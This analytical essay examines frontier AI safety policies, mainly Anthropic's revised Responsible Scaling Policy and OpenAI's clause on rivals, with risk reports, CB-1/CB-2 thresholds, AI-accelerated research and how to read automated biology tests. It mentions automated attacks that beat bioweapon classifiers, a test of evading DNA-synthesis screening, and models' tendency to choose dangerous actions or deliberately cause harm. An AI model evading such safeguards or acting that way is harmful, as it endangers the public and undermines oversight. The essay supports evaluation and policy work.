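Anthropic used this argument to justify rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic wrote that if one company paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It has since amended the policy four times, and the latest version listed on December 2 was 3.4, in force since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

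The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model over CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it first used for Claude Opus 4. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

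Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry differ more for CB-2. Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. Its recommendation to the industry also covers well-funded attackers, and would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organization. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own.

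A strong argument is more flexible than a fixed list of controls, which can become outdated before a model reaches the threshold. But the argument is much harder to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ideally decide whether each argument is adequate.

Anthropic's own plans are also weaker than its old commitments. Many appear in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. According to Anthropic, it finished one goal, on testing its own safeguards, more than two months early. It postponed the first deadline for an ambitious security research project from May to September so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements, and decided not to set a planned new goal on data retention. These decisions may all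 have been sensible, but outsiders can rely less on a developer that can revise its goals this easily than on one that has promised to hold back a model.

### Risk reports and marginal risk

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and says whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It then determines whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, explains why. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

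Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under these rules. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, notes that Anthropic put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk.

The policy does not specify how large the benefits must be or what level of risk would require Anthropic to stop. The old rule required a particular set of safeguards if Anthropic failed to show that a model was below a threshold. Now a worse risk rating requires a fuller explanation, and the company's leaders decide what else to do.

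Anthropic set stricter rules for arguments based on marginal risk. It may judge that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and still go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little. In that case it must publish four more things:

- How its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, now and in the near future.
- How this comparison affected its assessment.
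- What benefits it sees in keeping its models available or advancing the frontier.
- What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This requirement is a check on the executives because it takes the final decision away from them when they have the most convenient excuse for going ahead.

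However, someone has to decide whether the role was "major", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The rule applies to the periodic report, so it is less clear who must approve a marginal risk argument for a model released between reports.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. It rated the risk from known and novel chemical and biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

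The low rating for novel weapons depends heavily on the models' safeguards and on how likely states with weapons programs are to try to get around them. Anthropic had written in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programs, but it did not think those states were making it a priority to get around the safeguards.

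Anthropic was more explicit about how it estimated another danger, that its models might deliberately cause harm. It multiplied the probability of the problem, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepted this formula as true by definition but did not know how anyone could measure its parts. Anthropic's individual claims supported a rating of "very low" risk, but it raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Raising the rating is a reasonable response to doubt, but someone still has to choose how far to raise it, and the higher rating has no particular consequence.

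The contractor error shows how badly an estimate that relies on safeguards can go wrong. The error lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web, so one of Anthropic's main protections was not working for contractors when the company published its first Risk Report in February. Anthropic downgraded the February verdict in August. A mistaken capability finding would have been no better, but capability testing happens before release, when the company is looking for problems, while a safeguard has to keep working every day afterward.

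Safeguards can also be weaker than they appear in tests. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around its biological weapons classifiers. It later had an automated system attempt the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can use the system to find and fix weaknesses sooner, but a risk estimate based only on the human results would have been too low.

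### Why Anthropic revised CB-2

Anthropic had revised CB-2 on May 26, in version 3.3 of its policy. Its stated reason was to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording about expertise made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic also changed other parts of the definition.

| Part of the definition | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers | Replaces the scarce expertise that is the main barrier |
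| Example of an attacker | A moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

The new definition therefore covers a narrower range of help but a wider range of harm. A model that could replace a leading specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would now count, whereas under the February wording it might not have. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic simply made the threshold easier to stay below. The claim that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold is also harder to support, because it requires showing that the model could help with weapons much worse than COVID-19.

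But the stricter requirement about help was the one that mattered for Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could help attackers but not replace experts. Anthropic updated its roadmap in October, but the section on future risks still uses the February wording, so readers could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which document they read.

Supporters of weighing overall risk can reply that the CB-2 label made little difference. Anthropic's main plan for a CB-2 model was to apply protections to a wider range of biology uses, and it had already done this for Fable 5. The label would have mattered more for security. Anthropic recommends that companies in the industry adopt much stronger protection against theft at CB-2, and a company that stays below the threshold can postpone this.

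### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI deals with competition through an exception to its usual rules. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with High or Critical capability, but allows the company to lower those requirements if a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
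- It must judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic have different policies for when they don't know what their rivals are doing. OpenAI's normal requirements stay in force. Anthropic promises to delay development and release when it is clearly in the lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, but it is not committed to waiting if it lacks good evidence about those competitors. It says that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

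OpenAI's rule is stricter on this point, although Anthropic separately promises to maintain its CB-1 safeguards regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI's clause could apply even to the safeguards for its most dangerous models.

Its second condition also has a weakness common to marginal risk arguments, because the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the risk already present. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). OpenAI avoids this problem when it decides whether a model is High, because it compares the model with the tools of 2021. CB-2's comparison with 2023 also keeps the baseline fixed. But the problem returns if a company uses rivals' latest releases to set its safeguards.

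The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but perhaps not by much, because a company could comply by being slightly more careful than the most careless developer in the world. Most of the protection has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

### Does competition set the standard?

Critics see this approach as shifting the burden of proof from developers to the public. Doubt counted against a company when it had to show that its model was below a threshold. If the company instead has to explain why the benefits justify the risks, doubt becomes one consideration among many, and people who disagree have to find the flaw in a long argument that the company wrote. They may also lack some of the evidence, since Anthropic can redact its public reports to protect trade secrets or prevent misuse. Outside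 review could help, but METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automated research.

The benefits are particularly easy to define too broadly. The August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. These benefits may be real, but they are not specific to any one model. If a careful developer's presence at the frontier is valuable enough, it could justify almost every release that keeps the developer there. A useful risk-benefit determination would identify what this model does for its users that an older or more restricted one would not.

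Defenders answer that the old approach encouraged companies to hide risk. A developer that can release a model only if it passes has a strong incentive to conclude that it passed. If it can release the model either way, it has less to lose by describing the danger honestly. Anthropic has promised to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

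The August report gives this defense some support. In it, Anthropic disclosed the contractor error, raised one of its risk ratings and revealed an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the reports but changed his mind, and praised the company for publishing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He also liked that the report covered both absolute and marginal risk. But candor helps the public only if it eventually affects what the company does, and Mowshowitz found that Anthropic sometimes conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

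Anthropic's promises about competitors also do not cover the most dangerous kind of competition, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead, and not all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover, but does not commit to doing so. Both promises also concern only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only the CB-2 threshold would not trigger them.

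By November, Anthropic was much closer to having to apply the first promise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company declared the automated research threshold met, based on expected future models. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up.

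The pause is evidence against the harshest reading of version 3, that Anthropic would use its rivals as an excuse whenever caution became a disadvantage. It does not settle whether one company's restraint lowers total risk, which depends on how far ahead the company is. Withholding a model keeps its abilities out of attackers' hands only until someone else catches up, so it achieves little if attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. Marginal risk is therefore a better argument for a company that is behind than for the leader, which usually faces the hardest decisions.

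A developer can withhold a model from the public without slowing development. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used it internally. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence if its competitors slowed down and it did not pause internally. Pausing release protects against misuse by customers, but it may do little about the race described in the collective action argument.

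### Model H under each version

Under an approach like Anthropic's, the company could release Model H next week with its CB-1 safeguards, without waiting for the trial. It would publish an analysis that treats the capability as uncertain, estimates the remaining risk, and explains what the public gains. To make the analysis useful, the company should also state how each possible trial result would change its risk estimate.

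To justify weaker safeguards by arguing that similar help was already available, the company would need to show which models provided it. This would be difficult if its own model led the general benchmarks, although a model that leads in coding or reasoning may not lead in biology. Under Anthropic's rules, the board and the trust would have to approve a periodic Risk Report that relied heavily on this argument, but it is unclear whether they would have to approve the argument before Model H's release.

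OpenAI's clause would probably not help by next week. The company has not determined whether its own model is over the threshold, even with full access to it and a trial under way. It is unlikely to confirm rigorously that a rival's model is over a similar threshold, or to know enough about the rival's safeguards to compare them.

A company that weighed only harms and benefits would compare what people would lose by waiting five more weeks for Model H, until the trial ends, with how much the result might change the release. Waiting gains little if strong safeguards are ready and the company would use them whatever the trial found. But if the safeguards are not ready and older models already meet most of the same needs, even a modest chance of serious harm could justify the delay.

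## Do high general scores predict dangerous capabilities?

Model H leads the general benchmarks, but its lead has so far played little part in the argument about its release. The four views first disagree about how much weight to give it. If models that are good at coding and reasoning are usually good at dangerous biology too, a high general score is evidence of danger that the company already has on release day, when the uplift trial is still in its third week. People who think danger must be ruled out would then be slower to clear the model. Those who think danger must be shown would answer that a model can be good at coding without being good at making weapons.

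Developers use general scores to decide which models need expensive danger tests, to apply an earlier model's treatment to a stronger one, and, in one case, to help define a threshold. A score can predict dangerous capabilities well enough for one of these uses but far too poorly for another.

### Screening models for danger tests

METR's template for pre-frontier developers screens models with a General Capability Threshold, a list of scores on general benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming. A model crosses the threshold if it matches or exceeds any score on the list. METR leaves the scores blank for each developer to fill in, but wants them set conservatively below the best results of early 2024.

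The developer also runs inexpensive benchmarks for dangerous capabilities from the start. One is a test on laboratory protocols, where the average expert scores 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 33%. The limits on these benchmarks are meant to be well below the scores of both experts and leading models. The third condition is that the developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. If a model fails any of the three conditions, the developer moves to more intensive testing, such as uplift trials.

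This is a modest use of general scores, since a low score excuses a developer only from the most expensive checks and a false alarm leads to some extra testing. The screen is of little use at the leading companies, whose models passed the scores of early 2024 long ago. They instead compare each new model with its predecessors, as Anthropic does when it skips uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

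Under METR's template, a developer can also sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of another model that has already been tested.

### Inheriting an earlier model's status

Anthropic explained its decision to treat Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 by writing that the model was "generally more capable than previous models", which it had conservatively treated as CB-1 too.

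If an older model might be dangerous and a new one is better, the new one might be dangerous too. This reasoning is attractive because it needs no new experiment, but it supports no stronger conclusion about the new model than Anthropic had reached about the old one. The chain of comparisons seems to go back to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic treated as dangerous as a precaution, so the comparisons can justify further precautions but can't establish that a model is dangerous. This distinction is easy to lose. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but in the detailed section it concludes only that the model may cross the threshold.

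A model can also be better overall without being better at everything. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly above Claude Opus 5 on Anthropic's general index but slightly below it on CoBench, a test of diagnosing problems that the company's engineers had faced. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 ranked in a different order on a virology test than on the index, and the two older models swapped places when Anthropic updated that test.

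Inheritance still makes sense for CB-1, since it would have been odd to remove safeguards from a stronger model just because nobody had repeated the slow experiments. The argument is most reliable when the two models come from the same company and have similar training data. A weaker model from a rival would be less informative about Model H, because the two companies may have trained their models on quite different amounts of biology.

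### A threshold partly defined by general progress

General scores play a larger role in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under its current policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two main parts:

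- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the new rate with the one it would have expected, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

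Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 81-fold (9²), not 18-fold. This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by a factor of less than two. METR suspected that even the staff's estimate was too high.

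A general measure suits this threshold better than it would suit CB-1. Rapid general progress is a large part of the danger in AI research, since it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner than anyone had prepared for. In biology, a general score is at best a clue to a separate, dangerous skill.

### How the capability index works

Anthropic measures this progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. A simple average would be misleading because models take different sets of tests and some tests are much harder than others. In a common version of the method, a model with ability C should score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on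 a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once.

Anthropic sets the index's scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.2 to 169.0, while Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty, so the index can't reliably rank the three models. It is more useful for showing how fast scores rise over many releases. But Anthropic uses internal benchmark results, so its scores don't match Epoch's public ones. It also recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds models.

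The trend was already in dispute before Mythos 5.2. After Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic found that the trend line had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that model's system card. Anthropic attributed the change to human research. Claude Opus 4.7 was then close to the old trend of about 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the line without permanently steepening it.

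### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

A team from METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results from unreleased models. It published its conclusions on November 5. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

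Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a system card that placed the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted by Zinner). Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already compared the METR report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed the threshold. In the filing, made the day after the release, Anthropic declared the threshold met, partly because of its overall rate of progress.

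Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. That is a fair reading of the policy, because the second route to the threshold concerns the pace of progress at the whole company. A system card for a single model is therefore an awkward place to decide whether the company has reached the threshold by that route. METR (2026) had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, which is relevant to the first route but does not settle the second.

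Even with the index, there is considerable disagreement to be had about the pace of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. METR's own answer depended on the method and on which models it included. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of two in the public version of its August Risk Report, but in the private version thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

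| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates using other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's trend after a one-time jump | 1.63 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times |

The choice of baseline can also change whether the result passes the threshold of two times the baseline. By dprkay's reading, the steeper trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times a baseline of about 15 points but 2.1 times the 13.6 points in the Opus 4.7 system card. The two baselines come from different versions of the index and are not strictly comparable, but the measurement is not precise enough for a threshold of exactly two.

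In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings with a different explanation for the acceleration, which is that it came from training models to reason at length before answering. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, so the same kind of training may have given it the same boost a year later.

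METR's findings don't exclude this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. That doesn't rule out a better training method, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the change in late 2025. Outsiders can't weigh the explanations properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

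Some of this uncertainty counts toward crossing Anthropic's threshold, because the company only has to "expect" a doubling and find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. By that standard, the filing was easier to defend than the system card. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic could leave less room for interpretation in the next decision by choosing the baseline, benchmarks and set of models before it looks at the new results.

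### How closely dangerous knowledge follows general ability

The best-known evidence that models with higher general scores know more about weapons comes from *Safetywashing* (2024). The paper compared language models' general capabilities, measured by combining their results on standard benchmarks, with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Knowledge of the biology questions had a correlation of 0.875 with general capability and 0.911 with the computing power used in training. (The paper gives both as negative numbers because it reverses the WMDP score, so models that know more score lower.) The correlations were also strong in chemistry and cybersecurity.

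A correlation of 0.875 means that general capability accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the biology scores (0.875² ≈ 0.77). This is a close relationship, but the general and biology tests are partly alike. A model that does well on one multiple-choice science exam will probably do well on another, as a person would.

WMDP does have the advantage of measuring a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses WMDP's nearly 4,000 questions for this reason. Most are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the toolkit measures the probability the model assigns to each answer instead of asking it to write one.

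A model's willingness to act dangerously appears only weakly related to its general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models choose dangerous actions and compared the results with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between general ability and safe behavior was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was also among the models most inclined to act dangerously. These results are about behavior, so they don't weaken the link between general ability and dangerous knowledge, but they give developers no reason to expect a more capable model to behave more safely.

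More recent WMDP chemistry scores barely separate the strongest models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2 and 77% for Kimi K3. Beam, the model the report introduces, scored 62.4%. The report calls Beam's abilities in this area limited, although guessing would give only about 25%. It also cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate the ability to make chemical weapons.

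A correlation calculated across weak and strong models also overstates how well general scores predict differences in dangerous knowledge among the strong ones. Suppose the general scores of leading models are only a fifth as spread out as those of all the models in the 2024 study, and dangerous knowledge still varies just as much around the trend. The correlation among the leading models would then be about 0.34, and general capability would account for only 12% of the variation in their dangerous knowledge. The one-fifth is invented, but correlations shrink in this way whenever researchers compare people or models from a narrow range. General scores are therefore much more useful for identifying models too weak to worry about than for judging which of two leading models is more dangerous.

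The most useful correlation would be between a model's general ability and how much it helps people in practice. To calculate it, researchers would need to run the same uplift trial on many models. Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial, but they let participants use models from three companies, so it did not produce a separate result for each model.

### When the two come apart

Developers can weaken the link between general scores and dangerous capabilities by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks but had much less knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant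 text (a token is a word or part of a word). This was far less effective on the filtered models than on models with conventional safeguards.

This shows that a developer can reduce a model's dangerous knowledge without lowering its general scores. It is less clear how much protection filtering would give in a leading model. The models tested were small, and they could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A strong model with web search might find much of what its developer had removed.

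A general screen can miss specialized biology models. It would miss the protein model that sets the alert line in Anthropic's test on altered viruses, because that model can't hold a conversation or write a program. METR's condition about training on biological data is meant to catch models like this.

General scores can also rise because a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, the model did much better than earlier ones at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on two tests that required more judgment, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual arguments.

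*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks than to public ones, which would inflate its index. METR got a lower estimate using all developers' models. One explanation it considered is nearly the opposite, that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. People outside the companies can't easily tell which is right.

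A developer that relies on general scores will overestimate the danger of a model that was trained on filtered data or has inflated scores, and will miss the danger of a specialized one. Overestimating the danger does little harm if a high score only leads to more testing, but much more if it leads straight to restrictions on users. Missing the danger can be serious in either case.

### What a high general score justifies

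A high general score is a good reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because general scores are linked strongly enough to dangerous knowledge across a wide range of models, and an unnecessary test does little harm. Model H's developer could have predicted from the model's general results that it would need an uplift trial, and started one sooner. A low score is a reason to skip the most expensive tests only if the model also does poorly on cheap tests for dangerous capabilities and has no special training in biology.

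The case for adding safeguards based on general scores is weaker. If the company already protects an earlier, less capable model as though it were over CB-1, it should keep those protections on Model H until it has better evidence. But a high general score alone is a poor reason to add heavy restrictions for the first time. A developer with time to run general benchmarks usually has time for automated biology tests too, and those tests, though also indirect, are a closer substitute for the missing uplift trial.

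A general score can't establish that a model has crossed CB-1 or CB-2, because those thresholds depend on how much the model helps people make weapons. Anthropic's definition of the automated research threshold does include general progress, but the company still has to judge what is causing that progress.

The company should also avoid counting the same evidence twice for Model H. A model that leads the general benchmarks is likely to do well on an automated biology test, so Model H's 0.82 on that test is not an independent second warning. Once the company has the biology score, the general lead adds little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

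If the company had filtered dangerous biology out of Model H's training data, it would have a good argument against carrying over an earlier model's status to Model H. It would need to support that argument by running the biology tests with web search on, since an attacker would have web search too.

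## What an automated result over the line shows when human trials are missing

Until the uplift trial ends, the company's main evidence about Model H is therefore its biology score, which is just over the alert line. The score is informative but doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. Staff can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much the score should change their estimate of that risk.

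### The odds for Model H

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before testing the model, the company thinks there is a 20% chance it is over the CB-1 threshold. Suppose also that 95% of models over the threshold would score above the alert line, but so would 60% of models below the threshold.

Of 1,000 models that looked just like Model H before testing, 200 would be over the threshold, and 190 of those would score above the line. So would 480 of the other 800. Of the 670 models above the line, 190, or 28%, would be over the threshold. The result therefore raises the chance that Model H is over the threshold from 20% to only 28%, because 60% of the models that aren't over the threshold get the same result.

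Suppose the uplift trial would be positive for 80% of the models over the threshold and 10% of the rest, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the automated test. Among the models above the line, 152 of the 190 dangerous ones and 48 of the 480 others would then get a positive result. A positive trial would therefore mean a 76% chance that Model H is over CB-1 (152 out of 200), and a negative one an 8% chance (38 out of 470).

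| Evidence about Model H | Chance that it is over CB-1 |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| Automated test above the line | 28% |
| Automated test above the line, trial positive | 76% |
| Automated test above the line, trial negative | 8% |
| Automated test below the line | 3% |

The automated result moved the chance by 8 percentage points, to 28%. The missing human trial would move it further, either up 48 points to 76% or down 20 points to 8%, and the company should expect the downward move about 70% of the time. Whether the trial is worth a delay also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

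The automated test is useful for ruling out models that score low. In the last row of the table, only 10 of the 330 models below the line are over the threshold, so a low score would have almost ruled out that Model H was over it. Anthropic calls this kind of test a "rule-out" evaluation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and most of its tests were of this kind.

People's starting estimates also matter. Someone who began at 5% would be at about 8% after Model H's score, and someone who began at 50% would be at about 61%. The two would disagree slightly more than before, which helps explain why arguments over automated scores rarely end in agreement. A negative human trial would then bring them to about 2% and 26%.

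### How Mythos 5.1 scored on the CB-1 tests

Anthropic faced a similar case in September 2026, when it ran three automated tests relevant to CB-1 on Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored above the alert line of 0.80 on both long virology tasks. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, where the alert line is the experts' average of 0.221.

A model that is good at virology will tend to do well on all the tests, so these results are weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. Suppose the company behind Model H had three results above the line, each as informative as the one in the example. If it treated them as independent, it would calculate a 50% chance that the model was over the threshold. If the tests all measured the same ability, the correct figure would still be close to 28%.

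The scores also barely distinguish Mythos 5.1 from much older models:

| Model | Long virology task 1 | Long virology task 2 | Virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first long task in May 2025, slightly above Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes the scoring differently across system cards, so small differences between scores mean little. Claude models presumably got better at biology in the 16 months between the two, but the long tasks are saturated, which means that models score so high on them that the results no longer reflect further improvement.

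Models could still score higher on the virology questions, but every model in the table is far above the alert line. In the Model H example, a result that every model gets would leave the chance at 20%.

The third test measures whether a model could get around the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, while the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires meeting them for all ten. This is the only one of the three tests on which Mythos 5.1 stayed below the line, but Anthropic plans to retire it because its grading is unreliable, which also makes the low score less reassuring.

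Anthropic has changed the test's levels, though. In February it said a model would reach the higher level of concern by defeating every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September a model had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens on every method. It is unclear whether Mythos 5.1's single success would have counted under the February wording.

The scores can support little more than Anthropic's cautious conclusion that the model may be over CB-1.

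### Errors that make a model look too dangerous

A low alert line is the simplest cause of false alarms. Suppose the company behind Model H had set a higher line that 70% of dangerous models and only 15% of the others would pass. A score above it would have meant a 54% chance that the model was over CB-1, instead of 28%. But 30% of dangerous models would have stayed below that line, compared with 5% for the original. A company needs a low line to clear models safely and a high line to identify dangerous ones. It can set both on the same test, as Anthropic did for its long virology tasks, but models eventually pass the higher line too as the test saturates.

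Comparisons with experts can also mislead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each benchmark question and could not consult colleagues. On the virology questions, they had to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. An average of 22% under those conditions is weak evidence of how well they would do in their own laboratories, where they would have time to try things and could ask other people.

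Companies may also deliberately err on the side of caution. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and reported the highest score any of them achieved on each biology test. The best scores could come from different versions, so there may have been no single version that did that well on all the tests. This is reasonable when the aim is to rule out danger, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the released model is dangerous.

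### Errors that make a model look too safe

Other errors, such as weak elicitation, lower the score. They can't explain a false alarm, so they matter less for Model H, which has already scored above its line, than for a model that scored just below one. If weak elicitation meant that only 70% of dangerous models scored above Model H's original line, and nothing else changed, a model scoring below it would have a 16% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%.

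In Anthropic's RNA test, for example, Mythos 5.1 could use a million tokens for each attempt, and outside reviewers estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They compared the price of the tokens, about $50, with wages of roughly $150 to $250 an hour for researchers in the field. Comparing wages with a computing bill is necessarily rough, and the model also had a powerful graphics processor. But the reviewers were right to recommend that Anthropic give the model more computing and show how the score changes.

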